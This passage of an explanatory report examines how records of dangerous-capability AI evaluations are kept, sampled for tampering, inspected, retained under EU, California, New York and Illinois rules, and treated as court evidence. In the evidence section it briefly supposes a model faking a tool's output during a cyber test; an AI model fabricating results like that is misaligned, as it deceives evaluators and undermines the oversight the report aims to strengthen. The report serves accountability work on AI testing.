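An inspector must in any case confirm what the redactions conceal. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a redacted answer in which labels such as "4 REDACTED PROTOCOL STEPS - approx. 600 words" replace the dangerous text. The example also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader learns a good deal about the task from this, but an evaluator could attach the same label to 600 words of nonsense, or use it to hide the sentence in which the model got a crucial step wrong. The digests would match in both cases.

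### How many transcripts to inspect

Software can check every digest in a run without anyone reading the text, but this reveals only changes made after registration. To find a transcript falsified earlier, an inspector has to compare it with the developer's record of the same request, read it and mark it again. Reading each transcript takes an expert's time and exposes one more person to hazardous material, so inspectors may want to read only a sample.

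Suppose somebody has altered a share *p* of the transcripts, and the inspector draws *n* at random:

chance of meeting at least one altered transcript = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the transcripts have been altered, each random draw has a 95% chance of picking an unaltered one. The chance that 59 draws all miss the altered transcripts is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspector has a just over 95% chance of drawing at least one.

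| Share altered | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered transcript they see. If 5% of the transcripts are altered, an inspector who notices only half of the altered ones needs 119 draws instead of 59. Even after 59 clean draws, a run of 1,000 transcripts could easily still contain 20 or 30 altered ones.

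The formula is for large sets. In a small set, the inspector needs fewer draws because no transcript comes up twice, but still has to read a large part of the set to find a few alterations. Four marks decided which side of the threshold Heron's score fell on in run 7. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of four altered transcripts among 100, an inspector would have to read 52, so it would be reasonable to read them all. If six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched after the July incident had been altered, the inspector would have to read about 55,000 for the same chance of finding one. Random draws are therefore a good way to expose widespread tampering but a poor way to find a few decisive cases. The inspector should read every transcript whose mark a reviewer changed, then draw at random from the rest.

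Nobody who could have altered the transcripts should choose which ones are drawn, or know the choice before the root is in the register. An evaluator who knew the inspector would ask for transcript 58 could make sure 58 was in order. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts that it gave the outside researchers after the July incident, so a calculation like this one would not have been valid for that set.

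If the inspector chooses which transcripts to open, the public can't tell whether the choice was random. Public random numbers can make the choice instead, as they did when participants were allocated in the laboratory trial. The evaluator could register the root on Monday, along with a rule for turning a number into a list of transcripts, and both sides could then apply the rule to the random number that NIST publishes at noon on Tuesday. This prevents the inspector from influencing the list and the evaluator from predicting it before registering the root. The evaluator must then open every transcript on the list, and any it refuses to open should be counted as altered.

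### Where the inspection takes place

Evaluators and developers can give access in several ways, and can combine them:

| Arrangement | Who reads what | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone reads the methods, scores, limitations and a harmless example | Whether the test was well designed | Nobody can check the score |
| Sealed annex | A regulator receives the full report and selected transcripts | Whether the public version is a fair account | The regulator may lack the time or experts to read it, and has another copy to protect |
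| Supervised reading room | Approved inspectors read transcripts on the custodian's premises | Whether the marks and redactions are right | The custodian controls the computers and the opening hours |
| Cleared government staff | Officials read everything, including classified material | Whether the result matches what the government knows about real threats | The public can't examine their reasoning |

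The ISED post recommends maximum transparency by default, with large exceptions for hazardous tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credits the post to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and calls it a case for maximum transparency. The post recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know exactly how a test got past their safeguards. The public would learn how the evaluator made and validated a hazardous question set, and might see invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could receive the real questions.

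Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that outside evaluators can have to information about a developer's own tests. At the first level, the evaluator gets only assertions about the results. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The second level adds a detailed description of the methods. Only the third includes full internal reports and transcripts, and the paper places this level beyond the current state of the art. An evaluator could therefore have the best access now in use and never see a transcript of the developer's own biology tests.

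Charnock and colleagues recognise that such transcripts may contain hazardous details, and suggest redacting whatever isn't central to the result. Redaction will help less with a hazard test, because the dangerous passage is often the evidence. Reading rooms, escorts, background checks and expiring accounts, which they also suggest, fit better. So does their suggestion to record each file a visitor opens, which creates a chain of custody for the inspection itself.

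*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also mentions using AI to summarise material that can't be shared directly. Someone would have to check those summaries against the originals, since the AI readers in the July investigation made mistakes.

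### How much should the public see?

People who favour more disclosure argue that testing is a young science and improves through criticism. Developers often test under severe time pressure, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* contends that disclosing more would let a wider pool of reviewers contribute insights and improve the methods. As a warning, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. If a company alone decides what to withhold, it can hide a flawed test as easily as it can hide dangerous information.

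The argument for caution is that an evaluator can release a withheld record later but can't take back a published one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends wider sharing only where there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. It also worries that attackers would learn which model to try from a report that identifies one as poorly guarded and unusually good at producing harmful material. The Forum's members are AI companies, which also benefit commercially from secrecy, but the danger is still real.

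Both camps want reports to include an example question with the hazardous details removed. Their sharpest practical disagreement is over elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want the public report to describe how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, while the Forum would share most of this only within trusted networks. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favoured publication but says there wasn't sufficient consensus.

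Some experts consulted by the Forum argued for more openness about claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability than about other findings. Outsiders especially need to check such a claim, and if it is true, the model's answers should contain less that could help an attacker. This is a good rule for methods and summary results, but it doesn't justify publishing every transcript, because a model that scores below its threshold can still answer some questions correctly, as Heron did with 44.

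McCaslin and colleagues offer a workable compromise in their standard. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. For elicitation, the report could state how many hours the evaluator spent and its general approach, and the independent party could check the rest.

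### Trusting the inspector

Under any of these arrangements, the public has to trust someone who has seen the withheld material. METR's judgement that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable is useful evidence, but a reader can't check it without reading the redacted passages.

It therefore matters who chooses the inspector and who decides that an inspection is needed. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar and notes that Anthropic itself judges whether the second is met. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. This takes part of the decision away from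 management but keeps it within Anthropic's own structure. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors publicly disclose their financial ties, making people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and having a separate body supervise the auditors.

An inspector can also publish details along with the verdict. Sato, who works at METR, listed in an online comment what METR had removed from a report on an OpenAI model, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Readers then knew what kind of evidence was missing, even though they couldn't see it. An inspector of run 7 could similarly publish the transcript numbers, the random number used for the draw, the marks that changed on a second reading and the reason for each redaction.

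Commitments let others challenge an inspector's statement about the transcripts. If the custodian keeps the transcripts and salts, a second inspector with different loyalties can open the same transcripts years later, confirm that they match the registered root, and contradict the first inspector.

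## Who must keep the records, and for how long?

A second inspector can contradict the first only if someone has kept the transcripts and must produce them. The closest precedent for AI tests is the rules that drug and chemical regulators wrote after they learned, in the 1970s, what can happen when nobody checks a testing laboratory's files.

### The Industrial Bio-Test case

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest testing contractors in the United States. Manufacturers paid it to test drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals, and regulators relied on its reports when deciding what companies could sell. In 1976, FDA staff who doubted one of its rat studies went to the laboratory to see the underlying records. Investigators found that employees had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it and had reported measurements nobody had made. Regulators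 later judged that most of the studies they audited were invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former officials of the laboratory of fraud.

The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice (GLP), which took effect in 1979 and are now Part 58 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted an international version in 1981.

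Under Part 58, a study director is responsible for each study and follows a written plan. The laboratory must keep the raw data, which are the original worksheets and notes needed to reconstruct the study. A quality assurance unit, "entirely separate from and independent of" the people doing the study, inspects the work in progress and checks the final report against the raw data. The unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, with its sponsor, start date and current status, so an inspector can find studies that a sponsor abandoned or never submitted.

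The finished records go into an archive with restricted entry and a named person in charge. If a study lasts more than four weeks, the laboratory also keeps a reserve sample of each batch of the test substance, so that others can check what the animals received. FDA inspectors can examine and copy almost everything except the quality unit's findings. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider its study in support of an application.

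Part 11 of the same regulations, which covers electronic records, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of every entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide the earlier value. Inspect's score-editing function works in much the same way, but direct edits to the log file bypass it. A drug-testing laboratory that used such software would need other controls to prevent those edits.

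ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. It also covers the validation of test methods and the uncertainty of results. An outside accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets the standard.

### Which laboratory duties suit AI tests

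| Laboratory duty | Equivalent for an AI test | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Master schedule of all studies | Register of all runs, including abandoned ones | GLP leaves out basic exploratory studies, but an exploratory AI run can reveal a dangerous ability |
| Separate quality unit | Staff who check logs and reports but didn't run the test | None, although the unit still works for the same company |
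| Reserve sample of the substance | Encrypted copy of the exact model version and its software | An outside evaluator rarely has the weights, so the developer must keep the copy |
| Archive with a named person in charge | The same, for transcripts, salts and signatures | Every copy of a hazardous transcript adds a risk of leaks |
| Inspection by the regulator | Inspection of transcripts and server records | US developers need no regulator's approval to release a model |

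The last difference matters most. A drug company has a strong reason to keep good records because the FDA can disregard a study that lacks them. An AI developer with poor records can still release its model in the United States, so a record-keeping duty would need some other penalty to enforce it.

A laboratory can follow every GLP rule and still use a method too insensitive to detect the harm in question, and the same limit would apply to AI evaluations. The rules mainly cover authenticity, integrity and completeness, while the scientists who assess the study decide most questions of validity.

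### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has the strongest powers over AI test records. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including "the results of its evaluation". They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 also requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

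Article 91 lets the Commission demand these documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating systemic risk. The developer may have to provide access through an API or hand over source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to a request.

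Developers' duties under the EU AI Act have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document their tests and the results, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to keep every transcript. The Commission could request a transcript as further information, but a developer can't supply one it hasn't kept.

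The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, so signatories have a practical reason to keep whole sets of transcripts. Five samples help explain a test but are unlikely to expose tampering, and the developer draws them itself. If somebody had altered 5% of a large set, five random draws would have only about a 23% chance of including an altered transcript.

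The chapter also commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to keeping records of serious incidents for at least five years. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. As NPR notes, EU law recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer, before releasing a new frontier model, to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The section also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

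The section's one retention rule applies to redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and "shall retain the unredacted information for five years". Suppose Heron's developer publishes a two-page summary of its biology tests and blacks out one paragraph. It must keep that paragraph for five years, but this rule doesn't require it to keep the transcripts it used to write the summary.

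Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists unpublished documents, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework as possible grounds.

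*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Verification would be hard if a company had deleted the transcripts behind its summary.

Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. As of December 2026, neither bill imposes any duty on developers or auditors.

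New York came closer to a proper rule on test records. The RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025, required developers to "document and retain detailed test results", according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the records had to be detailed enough for regulators and independent auditors to review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that developers had to undergo an annual independent audit and make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the state.

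These duties never took effect. The governor had already agreed on changes with legislators, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. The final version doesn't require an outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also seems to drop the duty to keep detailed test results, since it largely follows California's approach.

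The amended act applies from 1 January 2027, a delay that gives developers more time to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The act has a section on rulemaking, so the office may be able to set more detailed requirements, but developers can't yet know whether it will ask for test records.

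### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it requires annual audits of frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

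The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. It doesn't have to repeat any tests. But that section covers published summaries of results and false statements about risk, so a thorough auditor could trace some results back to their transcripts.

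The developer can make that harder to check later. To protect secrets or public safety, it may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". An auditor could read run 7's transcripts on the developer's premises and leave with no copy. If the developer later lost or changed the transcripts, the auditor would have nothing to compare them with. The auditor could avoid this by keeping a digest of each file it read, which developers would have little reason to forbid.

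The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. It must keep information that it redacts from published documents for five years. The law sets no retention period for the auditor's working papers, whereas US auditors of listed companies must keep theirs for seven years.

The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. The list of violations includes missing audits, false statements and unpublished documents, but not a failure to keep records. The state's access to the audit report is also unclear. The law entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency to see the report "with redactions", but another passage protects unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests. Legislators could fix both problems by adding retention to the list of violations and giving the state a right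 to inspect the full report.

### The September accord and the position today

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so it gives the public no legal remedy if a developer shows its auditor only a summary.

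| Rule or pledge | What it provides for test results | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation with results, available to the Commission | Commission may test the model | In force, with more time for older models |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed reports and random samples | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | In use by signatories |
| California SB 53 | Published summaries | No required audit | In force |
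| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules mainly for certifiers and auditors | Certification, and enrolment of auditors | Not in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published summaries | Annual audit from 2028 | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Transparency reports | No required audit | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Pledge to monitor capabilities | Outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

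None of these texts appears to impose a general duty to keep full transcripts of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The EU rules come closest because they let officials ask for samples and more information.

### How long is long enough?

Suppose Heron's developer releases the model in June 2027, redacts part of its published summary, and withdraws the model in June 2029. The table applies each retention rule to Heron, and the last row treats the model as if it were a newly approved drug.

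| Rule | Material covered | Earliest disposal date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Redacted part of the summary | June 2032, if the period starts at publication |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | June 2034, if Heron is the model that counts |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Technical documentation, held by a non-EU developer's representative in the EU | June 2037 |
| GLP, for a drug approved in June 2027 | Raw data and other study records | June 2029 |

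The AI rules set a longer retention period than the laboratory rule but cover fewer records. The FDA's laboratory rule requires the original data to be kept for two years after approval. An EU official could still ask for Heron's documentation in 2036 and find a summary whose supporting data no longer exists.

A retention period that depends on deployment also doesn't work for models that a company tests but doesn't release, such as OpenAI's research model in the July incident. Under GLP, if a study never leads to an application, the laboratory must keep its records for at least two years after the study ends. Models with downloadable weights cause the opposite problem, because people may keep using their copies indefinitely.

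Under a workable rule, a developer might keep transcripts for at least five years after the test or, if it released the model, five years after withdrawing it, whichever is later. It should keep an encrypted copy of the model and its software for the same period, because an auditor can't replay an answer without them. When the period ends, the custodian can delete hazardous text but should keep the digests, signatures and a dated list of what it deleted.

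### Contracts decide who holds what

Until the law is more specific, the contract between the developer and the evaluator settles most of these matters. Brundage and colleagues write that these contracts are tailored to each case and that the public rarely sees their terms. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication.

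When an outside evaluator tests a model through an API, the evaluator typically holds the harness logs, and the developer holds the server records, the weights and all the records of its own internal tests. The contract may require the evaluator to return or destroy confidential material afterwards, which could leave the developer with the only copy.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, writes that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It acknowledges that repeating a test may require complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, which is often difficult to achieve. It also points out that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards, which makes results hard to compare. Developers have good reasons to schedule tests around a model's readiness, but a company that decides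 when and how deeply its model is tested also influences which records exist.

Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

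### What an auditor takes on trust

Readers who learn that a company passed an audit need to know how much of the evidence the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Access to records | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Model access through an API and limited internal information | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents |
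| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Negligence and selective reporting of favourable results |
| AAL-3 | Full access, detailed logs and records of computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs |
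| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, and surprise inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor of Heron's biology score would largely accept the developer's account of its internal tests. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of those tests and check statistically whether the released model matched the tested one. At AAL-3, the auditor could also use the developer's records of computing use to look for runs that the developer had left out of its account. At AAL-4, the auditor would no longer assume that the developer's own monitoring systems were trustworthy.

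In January 2026, the paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations and could benefit from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they require auditors to state what they didn't check.

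Evaluators can use cryptography before AAL-3. Signing and timestamping the log of one test is much easier than applying cryptography across a whole company, as the paper's higher levels do.

### AEF-1 and embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators that adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, as SecureBio did when it disclosed that it had four days with Astra. These disclosures help readers judge whether an evaluator had the time and freedom to do the work.

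*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's independence rules have serious gaps. The employment check doesn't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, so someone on the evaluator's staff could be negotiating for a job at the company under test. The standard requires disclosure if a competitor owns part of the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The standard also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

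The field is small, and some ties between evaluators and AI companies may be unavoidable. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. If evaluators can't avoid such ties, it becomes more valuable to keep records that someone without them could check.

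In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

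Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model long before release. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits the July incident, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

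Embedded evaluators could improve custody by observing a developer's internal tests, whose records the developer would otherwise control alone. They could register each run before it starts and send the log's root hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. But if they can only read the company's files and send nothing outside, the developer remains the sole custodian.

### Choosing a custodian

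| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness | Records it should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the weights, the server records and secure storage | Has a direct interest in the result | Model copy, server records, internal test logs |
| Evaluator | Can contradict the developer with its own log | Depends on the developer for access, and may be small or short of money | Harness logs, questions, draft reports |
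| Regulator | Can have legal powers of inspection | May lack experts, and becomes a target for hackers | Full reports and records in disputed cases |
| Separate archive | Needn't have a stake in the score | Somebody must fund, secure and supervise it | Digests, and encrypted copies of decisive transcripts |

Different records are best kept by different custodians. Developers should keep the model copy because each transfer of the weights creates a new opportunity for theft. They shouldn't have the only copy of the test log, particularly when a low score allowed them to release a model with weaker safeguards.

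The FDA leaves most raw data with the laboratory and relies on its power to inspect. An AI regulator could likewise leave most records with the developer if it had the power to inspect them, held their digests and could penalise a developer whose files no longer matched. If it did store hazardous records, it would need an exemption like Illinois's from public-records laws.

A separate archive is the most useful addition for tests that decide a release. The evaluator could encrypt the transcripts and deposit them there without giving the archive's staff the means to read them. To prevent any one party from opening the files or blocking access, the evaluator's software could split the decryption key into three shares, so that any two would be enough to recover it. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the method in 1979. In simplified form, the software hides the key as the point where a straight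 line crosses the vertical axis:

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

In this example, the key is 7, the value of *y* where a line crosses *x* = 0. The evaluator gets the point (1, 10), the regulator gets (2, 13), and the archive gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. After the split, the software has to destroy the original key, because anyone with a copy could open the files alone.

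If the evaluator closed or the regulator lost interest, the other could still open Heron's transcripts with the archive. The developer would have no share, so it could not veto an opening. It might object that two outside bodies could expose its secrets, so the contract should specify who may request an opening and where the inspection takes place.

The contract should also cover what happens to the records if the evaluator closes. Under GLP, a closed laboratory's records go to the study's sponsor, usually the manufacturer. That rule would work badly for AI tests because the developer would receive records that could contradict its own claims. The records should go to the archive or to another evaluator instead.

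A single nonprofit may be unable to get such terms from a developer that can choose another tester. Evaluators could ask for them together by adding a section on records to AEF-1. The section could give the evaluator the right to keep its own log, deposit an encrypted copy and publish the digest. It could also require the developer to give notice before deleting its records of the test.

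## What weight would the records carry in court or before a regulator?

If a dispute over an AI test reaches court, a judge first decides whether the records can be considered as evidence, which lawyers call admissibility. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how persuasive the admitted records are, which is their weight. They may find a log unconvincing even if it meets every rule on admissibility.

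As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI evaluation log. Any forecast of how one would be treated has to rely on analogy with records that courts know better, such as phone data, laboratory reports and company accounts.

Suppose Heron's developer announces that the model scored 38% on an outside evaluator's biology test, well below the 45% threshold, and releases it without stronger safeguards. The evaluator's log of that test, run 8, shows 52 correct answers out of 100. A state sues the developer for making a false statement about catastrophic risk and offers the log as evidence. The developer stands by its 38% and suggests that somebody at the evaluator altered the log. It also says the grading model marked too many answers correct.

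A claim under state law would normally go to a state court. California has its own evidence code, but most states have modelled their rules on the Federal Rules of Evidence, so suppose this case is in federal court.

### Authentication

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, describes this standard as low. An engineer who ran the test could meet it without a digest or a signature, by testifying that she recognises the file and explaining how she produced it.

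Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate a record by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions that discussed this method between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them, while 13 mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge.

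The route can be harder than it looks, because the word "accurate" raises the question of reliability. A New York judge declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages before trial because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In Mississippi, a judge found certificates for a delivery truck's location data insufficient because they didn't address the system's accuracy. A lawyer who offered run 8 this way should expect the developer to cite the harness's bug fixes, such as the one for correct answers that Inspect marked wrong because they were in bold.

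Since December 2017, two further rules have let a written certificate replace the live witness. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that they combine proof that a system produces accurate results with an older procedure for certifying business records. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which are usually authenticated by a digest. A qualified person certifies that she checked the copy's digest and that it was identical to the original's (Law Journal Newsletters, 2018).

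Joseph stresses in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate can't simply assert that the record is genuine, and that the other side must receive written notice and a chance to inspect both the record and the certificate. For run 8, the engineer might certify that she computed the SHA-256 digests of the log on the evaluator's server and the copy on the state's disk, and that they matched.

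That match proves only that the copy is accurate. If someone had altered the original before the engineer copied it, the certificate would still be true and the copy would still be admissible. To answer the developer's allegation, the state would need the digest that the evaluator deposited elsewhere on the evening of the test.

Authenticity also depends on what the state claims the item is. Suppose the model faked a tool's output during a cyber test. The transcript is authentic if the state offers it as the file the harness saved, but if the state offers the page with the faked output to show what the tool actually returned, the fake is a good reason to exclude that page.

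Courts may eventually apply a stricter test when a party alleges an AI forgery. Under a draft Rule 901(c) in Furman's report, the developer would have to produce evidence that the log was fabricated, not just allege it, before the court would inquire further. The state would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. The engineer's testimony would usually not be enough, since a witness can honestly mistake a fake for the original. An outside timestamp and the developer's own request records could then determine whether the court finds the log authentic.

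The committee is keeping this draft in reserve. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge. The present system assumes that the people who decide authenticity can tell real from synthetic media well enough. A forthcoming article questions that assumption, according to its abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). A typed transcript gives jurors even less to go on than a video, because it has no lighting or lip movements that could look wrong.

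### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker, but there are many exceptions. An evaluation record contains several kinds of statement, so a lawyer has to assess each kind separately.

| Part of the record | Who is speaking | Likely treatment |
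|---|---|---|
| Heron's answers | No person | Not hearsay; the state offers them to show what the model wrote |
| Automatic times and request IDs | No person | Not hearsay |
| Marks from a grading model | No person | Probably not hearsay, but open to attack as unreliable |
| Marks and reasons from a human expert | The expert | Hearsay, unless the expert testifies or an exception applies |
| The developer's announcement of 38% | The developer | Not hearsay; the state offers it to prove that the developer made the claim |
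| Emails about the test by the developer's staff | The employees | Not hearsay against the developer, if they concern the employees' work |

The treatment of machine output follows cases such as *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), which involved a map marker that Google Earth had automatically placed and labelled with coordinates. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because no person had made the assertion. A label typed by hand would have been a person's statement.

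Furman's committee likewise thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would use hearsay law to fill this gap. If courts adopted his idea, a grading model's marks could be open to a hearsay objection that probably doesn't apply to them today.

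A court could admit the expert's marks under the business records exception in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the marking, and the organisation must make and keep such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

Records made for a lawsuit are harder to admit under the business-records exception. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway company offered a statement that its engine driver, who had since died, gave two days after a crash. The Supreme Court held that the statement was not made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation and not in running a railway. If an evaluator's experts re-mark 40 answers after every final run, those routine marks fit the exception. If the evaluator orders a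 special re-marking of run 8 after the state's lawyers call, those marks probably don't fit, and the experts would have to testify. An evaluator should therefore document every test in the same way, including those that nobody is likely to dispute.

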